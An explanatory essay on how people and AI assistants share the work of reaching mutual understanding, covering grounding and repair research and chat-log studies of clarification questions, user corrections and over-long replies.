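# How AI assistants divide the work of mutual understanding with their users

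## How people reach mutual understanding, and how assistants are trained

Grounding is the work people do in a conversation to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. They nod, ask which Joe the other person means, repeat a phone number back, and correct a reply that missed the point. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word in a different sense, for tying a model's text to sources or images.) Conversations with an AI assistant require this work too, and how much of it falls to the user may depend on how the developer trained the assistant.

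Suppose the owner of a small shop pastes a table of last year's figures into a chat window and types, "Which was our best month?" The table has columns for revenue and profit. The assistant replies that December was the best month, with revenue of $41,000, and adds four paragraphs on seasonal demand and what to stock next winter. The owner reads the reply, sees that the assistant went by revenue, and types, "No, I meant by profit." The assistant apologizes and says that the best month was March.

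The owner did most of the work in that exchange. The assistant guessed what an ambiguous request meant without saying so, then gave an over-response, an answer that covers more than the user asked. The owner had to read it, notice that it used the wrong column, type a correction and read a second answer. With a clarification request, which is a question about what the other party meant ("By revenue or by profit?"), the owner would have had one short line to read and one word to type. A single line giving December for revenue and March for profit might have taken even less effort. A follow-up question, such as whether the owner would like a comparison with the year before, would not have helped, because it takes the last turn as understood and asks for more. Clarification requests, follow-up questions, acknowledgments and corrections are all grounding acts, utterances used to establish mutual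 understanding.

### Contributions, evidence and effort

Much later research builds on *Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991). They start from common ground, which is what people in a conversation know or assume together and take each other to know. Saying something is not enough to add it to the common ground. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She misses the end of the question and says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. By their account, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he first uttered it.

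A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will register it and come to the same belief. By the end of A's presentation, B may believe one of four things: that nobody spoke, that A said something B did not catch, that B heard the words without grasping what A meant, or that B understood. Barbara believed she had understood most of Alan's question but had heard its final words without grasping what he meant, so she knew what to ask about. The assistant in the shop example replied as if it had understood, but it had not. A listener who wrongly believes they have understood has no reason to ask anything, so the mistake becomes apparent only in the reply.

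Barbara's "have a car?" is negative evidence, a sign that something failed. Clark and Brennan argue that people want more than the absence of such signs and look for positive evidence. The most common forms are an acknowledgment such as "uh huh" or a nod, a relevant next turn (answering a question shows that the person recognized it as one), and continued attention, which a speaker can read from the other person's eyes. If every acknowledgment needed its own acknowledgment, the exchange would never end. A relevant next turn avoids this because it accepts the last contribution by starting the next one.

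Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, think people rely on less evidence of understanding. *Repair* (Albert and de Ruiter, 2018) describes people as carrying on until something visibly goes wrong, and treating the lack of any sign of misunderstanding as good enough. The disagreement matters in typed chat, where the assistant's reply is nearly all the evidence a user gets and nearly always looks relevant. The answer "December" showed the shop owner that the assistant had recognized a question about months, but not how it had interpreted "best". Without the sales figure beside it, the owner might have carried on and planned a year around the wrong month.

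How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. The grounding criterion is the level of understanding they need before they move on, or in Clark and Brennan's wording, understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time, since a phone number that is nearly right is useless. Two people in the same conversation can also have different criteria. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep checking long after the child feels sure. Something similar can happen in a chat window, where a shop owner who is merely curious will type the same five words as one who is about to sign a lease.

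Under older principles of least effort, speakers should produce an utterance that the listener will grasp at once. Clark and Brennan give three reasons why speakers often don't: they are short of time, they make slips, and they may not know enough about the listener to word it well. So they say something rough and let the partner help. One speaker, unsure of a description, offered "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone that invited correction. Clark and Brennan explain this by the principle of least collaborative effort, according to which people try to minimize their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had earlier drawn this principle from experiments in which people described abstract figures.

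The principle of least collaborative effort applies to the two parties' combined effort, however they split it. Under this principle, the shop owner did nothing wrong in typing a vague question, provided that a quick exchange would take less effort than spelling everything out in advance. Running an assistant takes money and time, but no person on its side gets tired, so if only human effort counts, nearly all of the total is the user's. The assistant should then do whatever spares the user the most effort. Sometimes that means asking a question and sometimes making a good guess, because answering questions also takes effort.

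### What grounding costs, and what typing does to the bill

Clark and Brennan list eleven costs. The first two fall on the speaker, the next two on the addressee, and the rest on both. The last column of the table applies their list to text chat with an assistant.

| Cost | What takes the effort | Who pays | In text chat with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning what to say and how | Speaker | The user pays more for anything unfamiliar or hard to describe |
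| Production | Speaking, typing or writing it | Speaker | The user types; the assistant can fill a page in seconds |
| Reception | Listening or reading, and waiting for the turn | Addressee | The user reads at human speed, however long the reply |
| Understanding | Working out what the words mean, often with little context | Addressee | The user also has to spot what the reply took for granted |
| Start-up | Getting a new exchange going | Both | Opening a chat is easy; explaining the background again may not be |
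| Delay | Holding a turn back to plan or revise it | Both | The user can take an hour over a message without offending anyone |
| Asynchrony | Losing the precise timing of an "uh huh" or an interruption | Both | At most, the user can stop a reply partway |
| Speaker change | Handing over the turn | Both | Each handover takes a sent message and a wait |
| Display | Pointing at a thing or showing it | Both | The user pastes, uploads or describes it |
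| Fault | The consequences of a mistake | Both | One wrong guess can run through a long reply |
| Repair | Putting the mistake right | Both | The user types again, and often reads a whole new answer |

These costs trade off against each other, and their size depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan describe media by eight properties. People talking face to face share surroundings, see each other, hear each other, receive words as the other produces them, can send and receive at once, and keep their turns in order. Email lacks these six properties but has the other two, which let the reader go back over a message and the writer revise it before sending. Text chat with an assistant falls between them. Turns stay in order and a reply often appears as the model generates it, but each side waits for the other to finish, and users have to type out the confusion they could show with a look in person.

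But the written record stays on the screen, so the owner can scroll up to check which figures the assistant used, which a listener can't do with speech. The assistant may lose parts of the record over longer periods, because some systems compress old conversations into a stored memory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether things the two parties settled survive that compression.

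A 1984 experiment by Cohen, which Clark and Brennan discuss, gives some idea of how typing alone changes a conversation. Tutors told students how to assemble a pump, some by telephone and some by keyboard. On the telephone, a tutor would first get the student to find a part ("there's a little plastic blue cap"), wait for a "yep", and only then say what to do with it. At the keyboard, tutors named the part and gave the instruction in one turn. According to Clark and Brennan, typing takes more effort than speaking, and changing speakers takes more effort at a keyboard, so people put more into each turn and check understanding less often. They expect this to lead to more misunderstandings, each of which takes more joint effort to repair.

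One would expect long turns with few checks even between two people typing to each other, which complicates any argument about training. Comparing typed assistant replies with spoken human conversation mixes up the effect of the model with the effect of typing. But the effort of typing discourages a human tutor from writing four needless paragraphs. It doesn't limit an assistant, and the user still has to read the result. The problem grows when the output is a program or a long document. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), on AI-assisted software development, points out that generative systems return things much larger and harder to inspect than a conversational agent's reply.

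### Kinds of repair

Repair means dealing with a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding after it arises. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes who starts a repair from who completes it. Each can be either the person whose words caused the problem or someone else, which gives four kinds of repair. Repairs also differ by the turn in which they begin.

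| Who starts it | Who completes it | Where it starts | In the shop owner's chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | Same turn, or just after it | The owner changes "best" to "most profitable" before sending |
| The speaker | The listener | Same turn | The owner writes "rent and so on, what's the word" and the assistant supplies "overheads" |
| The listener | The speaker | Next turn | The assistant asks "By revenue or by profit?" and the owner answers |
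| The listener | The listener | Next turn | The assistant writes "You mean last year; the table stops in December" |
| The speaker, once the reply shows a misunderstanding | The speaker | Third position | "No, I meant by profit" |

In ordinary talk, speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues attribute this to the speaker having the first chances to make a correction, during the turn and just after it. Listeners hold back, often slightly longer than they need to, and when they do step in, they mostly point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. In chat, some self-correction is hidden because the log doesn't record the changes a user makes to a message before sending it.

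Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, found that speakers build third-position repair from up to four parts: an opening such as "no", an acceptance (rare, and mostly used when the other person has mistaken a remark for a complaint and apologized), a rejection of the wrong reading ("I don't mean that"), and the repair proper, usually starting with "I mean". In one recording, a press officer at a civil defense headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters, and the officer explains that the question was about the roads. Schegloff calls this position the last opportunity that conversation systematically provides for catching a misunderstanding. A user who misses it is likely to leave with an answer based on the assistant's misreading.

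The standard terms can mislead anyone measuring how much work each side does. "No, I meant by profit" counts as self-repair, like fixing a typo, because the trouble began with the owner's own vague question. But the owner typed it only because the assistant had guessed wrong. A tally of self-repairs would not separate this correction from a fixed typo, so it would hide the work that the assistant's wrong guess created for the owner.

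Listeners do much of the work of reaching mutual understanding. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. In nearly all of them, the listener made an open request ("Huh?"), asked about one part ("Who?"), or offered a guess for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). The more specific the request, the more of the joint work the listener does and the less the original speaker has to add. "Huh?" would always take the listener the least effort, but people in all 12 languages tended to choose the most specific form they could. The request and the fix together were about as long as the turn that had caused the trouble.

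That finding gives a rough human standard for an assistant. "By profit, you mean?" lets the user answer with one word, while "Could you clarify?" leaves the user to work out what was unclear and fix it. The standard is rough because Dingemanse and colleagues measured effort by the length of what people said, which leaves out the effort of thinking, and because they recorded family and friends talking face to face. Written conversation can go differently even between humans. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users widely start repairs but often don't complete them.

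### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it might follow the shop owner's question with a second question, as if filling in a form. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good responses, and it learns to treat a request as something to answer. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke &amp; Why*, a practitioner's handbook, that this stage "teaches form".

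The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model to favor responses that people, or another model, judge better. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the two best-known methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. *WildTrace* (2026) gives the usual form of a DPO record as a triplet (q, y⁺, y⁻) of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one. The prompt may contain earlier turns, but the judgment covers only a single response, and the triplet doesn't record what the user had to type next, which is one reason to suspect that this stage discourages questions.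 Preference optimization is now seldom the last stage. Developers also use reinforcement learning with checks that a program can run, such as tests on code, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes a general move to systems with many stages. This makes it hard to attribute a habit in a finished product to any one stage.

### Cost shifting

Cost shifting is assistant behavior that leaves the user with more work than an available alternative would for an equally good result. The shop owner's exchange fits this definition. Both columns were in the table, so the assistant could have asked which month to use or given both, and the owner would have gotten the answer for March with less reading and typing. If the owner had never noticed the mistake, the exchange would have been short and easy, but the answer would have been wrong. That failure is worse than cost shifting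 and distinct from it, and a measure based only on effort would count it as a success.

Judging whether the assistant's habit is bad requires comparing it with other ways of responding across all the cases that look alike to the assistant, so one exchange isn't enough. If nine in ten owners who type that question mean revenue, a brief guess spares nine people a question, and the tenth has to correct the assistant. Guessing may then be the better response. The four paragraphs on seasonal demand are harder to defend, unless enough owners wanted them.

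An uneven split doesn't prove much either. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging work with AI by who carries the burden of repair. Based on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners, it describes a common pattern, "weak collaboration", in which the user keeps refining and correcting and has to infer what went wrong each time. Asking who does the repair is a good way to examine a transcript, but the interviews were not meant to measure how often the pattern occurs or whether another assistant would have spared the user this work. Larger samples can also leave the effect of the assistant unknown. The 250,000 conversations in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) can show what users do when something goes wrong, but each conversation happened only once, with one assistant, so there is no way to compare how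 another would have done.

*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) reports that users working with a personalized assistant tried to correct a failure of grounding in 8.9% of their turns, while the assistant did so in 1.5% of its own. Some imbalance would remain even with an ideal assistant, because only the user knows for certain what they meant. The generic assistant in the same study, which had less information about its users, made more such attempts, mainly by asking more clarification questions. An assistant may therefore ask fewer questions because it leaves the user to fix misunderstandings, or because it already has the information it needs.

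A better study would give comparable users the same tasks with assistants that differ only in how they handle ambiguity, then follow each conversation until the user has a result of the same quality. It would measure all the user's work, including typing, reading, checking and answering the assistant's questions. If users of the assistant that guesses do more work for the same result, that assistant is shifting work onto them. Showing that preference optimization is responsible would also require comparing versions of one model from before and after that stage, on the same prompts and in the same medium. A gap between a finished assistant and people talking face to face could come from the training, from typing instead of speaking, or from both.

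## Whose effort people save in conversation

The complaint that assistants push work onto their users assumes that people follow the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that two people in conversation keep their combined work down, each doing a little extra if it saves the other more. If people instead save their own effort and leave the other person to cope, an assistant that guesses and waits for a correction is behaving much as a human partner would. Comparing assistants with people would then give users little reason to complain, so the strength of the evidence for the principle matters.

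### The tangram experiment

The principle comes from an experiment with eight pairs of Stanford students, reported in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). The students in each pair sat on either side of a screen, each with a set of the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure built from seven simple shapes. The same figure might remind one person of an ice skater and another of a ballerina. One student, the director, had cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the matching set the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time, and took about 25 minutes in all.

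In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they needed 8 words and about one turn. The error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%.

The drop from 41 words to 8 doesn't show whose effort people were saving, because it counts only the directors' words, and a director who cared nothing for the matcher would also want to say less. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs base their case for joint saving on how the pairs arrived at the shorter descriptions. Directors often began with a phrase they could tell was inadequate, and the matchers helped them improve it, whereas older theories have the speaker working alone and using the shortest phrase that will pick out the figure. In the first round, matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements. On 37% they added a detail themselves and asked the director to confirm it ("kind of standing up?"),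 and on 10% they replaced the director's description with their own. Matchers who wanted to save only their own effort could have answered every unclear description with "What?" When one director struggled with a figure that seemed to be carrying an upside-down hat, the matcher suggested "the guy that's pointing to the left", and the director used that name in the next round.

A later experiment, reported in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), timed the pairs, which is a better measure of joint effort because both people spend the time. The average round fell from 340 seconds to 49. The 32 directors then started again with a second matcher. The next round took 70 seconds if that person had sat beside the director as a silent member of the first conversation. It took 128 seconds if they had watched and listened from another room, even though both kinds of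 matcher had seen and heard the same things. With a complete newcomer it took 196 seconds, and directors went back to about 30 words per figure.

Directors gave up their short names when a new partner might not understand them. That was considerate, but it also served their own interest, since a confused partner would have slowed the director down too. Much of the evidence is ambiguous in the same way, because when two people share a task, sparing the partner effort is often also what takes the least effort oneself.

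### The case for individual effort

In *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Davies argues that people mostly save their own effort. Nobody measured the total work in the tangram experiment, and Davies thinks the directors avoided the work of composing a good description and left the matchers to make up for it. To compare the two accounts, Davies analyzed 32 dialogues by 16 speakers from the Map Task Corpus. In these recordings, one person, the giver, describes a route on a map, and another, the follower, has to draw it. Each has a map, but only about eight of every eleven landmarks appear on both, so each person knows things the other needs. The accuracy of the drawn route shows how well the conversation worked.

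Davies scored effort by how much planning an utterance seemed to need. Speakers gained points for what they did and lost points for leaving out something Davies judged the situation required.

| Level of effort | Example from the dialogues | Points if present | Points if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the conversation going | "Right" | +1 | −4 |
| Giving the partner what they need | A full answer to a question | +2 | −3 |
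| Keeping shared beliefs correct | "There is no youth hostel" | +3 | −2 |
| Starting a new part of the task | Asking where to go next | +4 | −1 |

A speaker loses the most points for leaving out the easy things because the obligation to do them is strongest. In one dialogue, the giver directs the follower to the top of the youth hostel without first asking whether the follower's map has one. Davies calls this a risk because the giver saves a question and the follower may have to deal with the consequences. The follower objects that there is no youth hostel, the giver carries on regardless, and the follower has to ask where it is.

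When givers described a route for the second time, to a new follower, the pairs took fewer risks and the drawn routes had fewer errors. But the dialogues got no shorter, and the points for effort did not fall. Speakers checked their partner's understanding about as often as before, with fewer omissions where a check was needed. Neither the length of a dialogue nor its total effort score predicted an accurate route. Balance did: pairs did better when giver and follower made similar numbers of high-effort moves, such as asking a new question or volunteering information. (Davies prints the same correlation, 0.820, for this test and for a different one, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

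Davies concludes that people dislike effort, spend a fairly fixed amount of it, and decide individually where it should go. An earlier experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs, which Davies reinterprets, gives this view some of its best support. Pairs worked out a driving route from incomplete maps. Wilkes-Gibbs told some people to learn the route well enough to direct a driver and others only to estimate how long the drive would take. Pairs with matching instructions later reproduced the route equally well, whichever instruction they had. Mixed pairs did worse, and the people with the more demanding goal did particularly badly. Wilkes-Gibbs thought these people had flexibly adapted to their partners. Davies finds it odd to call this flexibility when it hurt the people who showed it, and thinks the partners with the easier goal were unwilling to do more. A user for whom an answer matters a lot could end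 up in the same position with an assistant that treats every question as casual.

The dialogue study is weaker evidence against the principle of least collaborative effort than Davies suggests. Davies tested least individual effort with two predictions, that equal commitment helps and that total effort doesn't, but least collaborative effort makes both predictions too, so the results can't favor either account. The collaborative account also predicted shorter dialogues and falling effort, and neither appeared. But people saving only their own effort should also have cut back with practice, and Davies attributes the lack of a drop to the task, which repeats its form but not its content, unlike the tangram game, which repeats both. The risks people took could also fit either account. Most landmarks were on both maps, so a giver who didn't ask whether the follower had a landmark would usually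 get away with it, and both people would save a turn.

Davies does show that a pair can look cooperative without either person adding up their combined effort. Deciding between the two accounts requires cases in which one person's extra effort spares the other person some.

### Paying so that the other person doesn't have to

When two people look at a display from different sides, a speaker who says "on your left" has to work out the listener's view, while one who says "on my left" leaves that work to the listener. Schober (1995), in *Speakers, addressees, and frames of reference*, found that speaking from another person's viewpoint was harder than speaking from one's own, however far apart the two viewpoints were. According to Davies, the directors, who gave the descriptions, began from the matchers' viewpoint and moved over several rounds to neutral descriptions that depended on neither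 person's position. Schober's explanation was that neutral descriptions keep effort low for both people. Davies objects that the directors spared themselves the harder task and left the matchers with more work. That may be true of the later rounds, but the early ones are harder for Davies to explain, because directors trying to save themselves effort would have started with "on my left".

Requests for repair are another example. Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to ask the most specific question they can, although a vague one would be less work for them. In the transcripts, open requests like "Huh?" averaged under 4 characters, while guesses offered for confirmation averaged 13. People used open requests mostly when they had little choice. In the statistical model, the probability that a request would be open was 39% in ordinary conditions and 76 to 78% when noise, overlapping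 talk or some other activity got in the way. If an open request didn't solve the problem, the next request was open only about 17% of the time.

Dingemanse and colleagues see "an element of altruism" in this. Davies's doubt applies here too, because a precise question also benefits the asker by getting a quicker answer. But the asker does extra work first, and that work spares the other person from having to say as much. An assistant reading typed text doesn't have to deal with background noise, so it seldom has a person's excuse for asking a vague "Could you clarify?"

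Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, offer a model that helps to explain why the two accounts are so hard to separate. A speaker asks a listener to pick out an object from a grid, and the listener can see some objects that the speaker can't. Each decides how much weight, *w*, to give the other's point of view, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and chooses the weight that maximizes

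expected chance of picking the right object − *β* × *w*

where *β* is the price of taking the other's view. The chance of success depends on both people's weights, so each has to estimate how hard the other will try. If *β* is zero, full effort is best. At *β* = 0.1, the best weight in their simulation is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener.

Hawkins and colleagues describe this as a way of keeping joint effort down, but in their formula each person subtracts only their own effort. Subtracting the partner's effort as well would change nobody's choice, because one person's weight doesn't affect how much effort the other makes. When people share a goal and can't change each other's effort, selfish and considerate people behave alike. They behave differently when one person's shortcut makes more work for the other, for instance when a writer saves time by sending a long, unsorted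 message that the reader has to go through. Much of the work in a chat with an assistant can be shifted to the other side in this way.

Their first experiment tested whether speakers allow for what they can't see. In 83 pairs, one person typed descriptions into a chat box, a setting closer to an AI assistant's than recorded family dinners are. When curtains hid part of the grid from them, speakers added an average of 1.25 words, even though the shape alone distinguished the target from the other objects they could see. They added only 0.56 words when a similar object was in plain view.

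The second experiment, with 116 pairs, tested what happens when the speaker does less than the listener expects. Some speakers had to send scripted instructions from an older study, such as "the tape" when both people could see a cassette tape but only the listener could see a roll of sticky tape. Listeners chose the object hidden from the speaker on 51% of the critical trials, compared with 20% when speakers wrote their own instructions. Errors across both groups fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth, which fits the idea that listeners learn to compensate for an unhelpful partner.

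If users do the same, it could become harder over time to see that an assistant is shifting effort onto them. A user who has learned that an assistant never mentions its assumptions may start to spell everything out in advance. The logs would then contain fewer misunderstandings and corrections, even though the user was doing more of the work.

### What share an assistant should carry

People often put in effort that saves their partner some, but this evidence doesn't prove that they minimize the total. Even if they don't, an assistant can still be criticized for shifting work onto its users, because that criticism compares what the assistant did with something else it could have done for the same result. An assistant could be as considerate as the average person and still waste its users' time. The human evidence can show which ways of sharing the work are possible, but saying what an assistant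 ought to do takes a further argument, and people have offered several.

It seems right that whoever finds the work easier should do more of it. In the model from Hawkins and colleagues, more effort is worthwhile when it is less of a burden, and an assistant can reread a long document in seconds. If the goal is to keep total effort low, the assistant should take over any work it can do as well as the user can. But an assistant can also put its effort into the wrong things, such as another four paragraphs for the user to read. It saves effort overall by doing work that the user never has to look at, such as comparing the revenue and profit columns before answering, or work that makes the reply shorter.

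Davies found that pairs did best when both people took the initiative. This need not count against the argument, because each person in those pairs had landmarks that the other lacked, and no amount of effort by the giver could reveal what was on the follower's map.

The same point underlies a second argument, that some work has to stay with the user because only the user knows the goal. There is good evidence that effort can't replace missing information. In the second experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, errors under free instructions were most common when the target was a brush and the hidden object was a very similar brush. Speakers could add detail, but almost no detail they might think of would tell the two apart. An assistant that writes at length about what a user might have meant has much the same problem.

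People can take this argument too far, though. The tangram directors knew which figure they meant and the matchers did not, yet the matchers supplied much of the wording. In the shop owner's case, only the owner can choose between revenue and profit, but the assistant can notice that the table has both and offer the choice in one line. The user only has to make the choice, which may take a single word. Some users won't have a settled goal until they see the options, and the assistant's question helps them form one.

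Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also observe that in conversation "the heavier burden usually falls on the listener", who is best placed to judge whether they have understood. When a user types a request, the assistant is the listener, so by that standard it should be the one to notice, as far as it can, when the request is unclear. People don't always manage this either. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe listeners who let things pass, or even pretend to understand, because they don't want to offend the speaker or look incompetent.

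The third argument concerns responsibility. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that part of the work stays with the human however capable the model becomes. Only the human judges whether an output is correct, using standards that come from human practices, and only humans answer for what happens when someone acts on it. The output also has no standing until a person takes it up, even if only to reject it. Fenoglio considers these conditions built into the relationship, so no measurement of a model's abilities could overturn them. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Fenoglio argues that making a commitment means having a position among others who can challenge and penalize you, and that no behavior on a test could show that a model has such a position.

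This makes the thesis hard to refute but less useful here. The three conditions hold equally for an assistant that answers "December" and one that asks "By revenue or by profit?", so they can't help a developer choose between them. One might object that software already checks some model output before any person sees it, for example by running tests on code. Fenoglio would probably answer that people chose the tests and decide what passing them is worth. Even if that is right, when the assistant finds and fixes a bug by running those tests, the user can keep all of the responsibility while doing much less of the work. The thesis also rules out only that an artificial system could gain the kind of position that commitments require through capability alone. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it that position.

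The human's responsibility for the result does not mean that the checking should fall to the human too. Fenoglio compares the human to a pilot, who is still needed as aircraft systems grow more sophisticated. But a pilot who is responsible for the flight needs instruments that show when something is wrong even more. Similarly, an answer of "December, by revenue" lets the shop owner check what the assistant assumed without going back to the table.

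## Who clarifies and who corrects in real chat logs

Corrections like the shop owner's "No, I meant by profit" are easy to find in real chat logs. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects examples from students' conversations with ChatGPT, such as "no i mean without using boolean" and "no i mean about me". Counting these corrections and the questions an assistant asks before it answers gives a first measure of how users and assistants divide the work of understanding each other.

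Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, made a detailed count of clarifications and corrections in three collections of typed English conversations. In WildChat, members of the public used OpenAI's models for free in return for letting researchers publish the logs. Bing Chat was Microsoft's commercial chat service, which also ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, both sides are human, with one crowd worker playing a customer who wants to look up or book things and another playing the assistant. The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so these figures describe an earlier generation of assistants.

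### Labelling the turns

Shaikh and colleagues sort turns by what they signal about mutual understanding. Some advance it, such as an ordinary relevant reply, an acknowledgment or a follow-up question. In others, the user addresses a failure by correcting the assistant's misreading directly (repair), rewording the request (reformulation), or opening a new conversation within 30 minutes with a corrected or reworded version of the request (restart). The remaining turns deal with uncertainty. These include clarification requests and also over-responses, because the extra material may include what the user meant.

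A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels. To check its work, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand, reaching an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71 among themselves. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Raw agreement can look impressive when one label dominates. Suppose two people each mark 5% of turns as clarification requests, entirely at random. They will still agree on about 90% of turns (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905), nearly all of them turns that neither marked. Kappa takes this out:

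κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two people agreed on 95% of turns, their kappa would be only (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47. A kappa of 0.71 means that the raters' agreement was 71% of the way from chance to perfect. Shaikh and colleagues reached that figure after discussing their disagreements and relabelling. Much of the early disagreement was over whether a turn was a clarification request or a follow-up question, a distinction that matters for the results below.

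GPT-4o-mini averaged an F1 score of 0.75 against the final human labels. F1 combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. It scored 0.67 for clarification requests, based on only seven examples. The measured rates of rare acts are especially sensitive to labeling errors. If the model mistook one in a hundred ordinary replies for a clarification request, those mistakes would make up about half of a measured rate of 2%.

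| What Shaikh and colleagues counted | Person with a model | Person with a person |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs the assistant's reply | 18% of user turns | 3% |
| User reformulates the request | 5% of user turns | 4% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% of user turns | 3% |
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% of assistant turns | 2% |
| Assistant over-responds | 45% of assistant turns | 5% |
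| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Users also restarted earlier sessions. In WildChat, the only dataset that identifies its users, restarts made up 10.7% of sessions among users with several conversations.

### As few questions, six times the repairs

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely to start a clarification than humans, in this case the models' own users, who asked for clarification in 6% of their turns. But users and assistants have different jobs, and someone reading a long technical answer has more to ask about than a model reading a one-line request. The human assistants in MultiWOZ are a closer match, and they asked in about 2% of turns, the same as the models. However, users had to correct replies much more often with a model (18% of turns) than with a person (3%).

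Differences in the requests might explain this gap, but typing can't, since both kinds of conversation took place in writing. A customer who wants a cheap hotel in the north of town and an assistant with a list of hotels have few ways to misunderstand each other. WildChat users bring essays, code and half-formed plans. Asking a question in 2% of turns could be plenty for booking a hotel but far too little for working on an essay, so a fair comparison would need requests that were about equally ambiguous. Shaikh and colleagues say that differences between the datasets make direct comparisons difficult.

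The labels could also hide some of the human assistants' work. "Which part of town would you like?" asks for more information, so a labeller might well call it a follow-up question. But like a clarification request, it also fills in a missing detail before the assistant answers. In MultiWOZ, customers asked only 1.7 follow-up questions for each one the assistant asked, compared with 15.6 in the chats with models. The human assistants may therefore have been preventing misunderstandings with questions that the 2% figure leaves out.

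Politeness may also explain some of the 15-point gap. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs noted that people let things pass to avoid giving offense. Users have less reason to hold back with software, so they may correct misunderstandings they would have tolerated from another person.

The exact ratio of 18% to 3% is uncertain because some of the figures Shaikh and colleagues report are inconsistent. They list 490 dialogues and 980 messages for MultiWOZ, and exactly two messages per dialogue for the other collections as well. That can't be the full count, because a repair takes at least a third message. They also say that restarts, at 10.7%, are more common than repairs within a conversation, which doesn't fit a repair rate of 18%. Correcting these errors probably wouldn't remove the difference between 18% and 3%.

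The logs support the claim that people using these models spent far more of their turns on corrections than people using a human assistant did. They don't show whether a person answering the same WildChat requests would have asked more questions, or needed to.

Repair counts also miss misunderstandings that users never mention. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 100,000 WildChat conversations from reports of what happened in each turn. It found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many conversations ended after a single exchange, when silence could mean that the user gave up or that the answer was good enough. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without any overt sign fell to 50%, so a count of repairs would still miss about half of them.

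### Over-responses

Models over-responded in 45% of their turns, nine times as often as the human assistants. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, a user asks for a story. The assistant explains that a story needs a plan, starts on the plan and adds an example story. The user has to read the extra text and then type a correction, "Just give me the story, nothing else."

Covering more than the user asked can also save work. A single line giving the shop owner both months would have done so. The four paragraphs on seasonal demand also went beyond the question, and the 45% rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of reply.

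The time lost to unneeded text depends on how much of it people read. At 250 words a minute, 300 unneeded words take over a minute to read closely, far longer than it takes to answer a clarifying question like "By revenue or by profit?" But people skim, and if the answer comes first they can stop there. Extra text that answers the user's next question saves an exchange. Users lose the most time when they have to search a long list of possibilities for the one that applies, which a clarifying question would have spared them.

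The 45% also depends on the labeller. Potts and Sudhof used models to label a sample of 2,000 single-exchange WildChat conversations, and the models marked 17.2% of the replies as delivering too much. Shaikh and colleagues' average also covers Bing Chat and longer conversations, but much of the difference probably comes from where each labeller drew the line between a thorough answer and an excessive one.

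### Why failures come in runs

A user's first turn after a reply had a 12% chance of addressing a failure on WildChat and an 8% chance on Bing Chat. When the user's previous turn had already addressed a failure, the chances were 30% and 32%. Success also tended to repeat. The chance of an advancing turn rose from 32% to 47% on WildChat, and from 23% to 44% on Bing Chat, when an earlier turn had also advanced the conversation.

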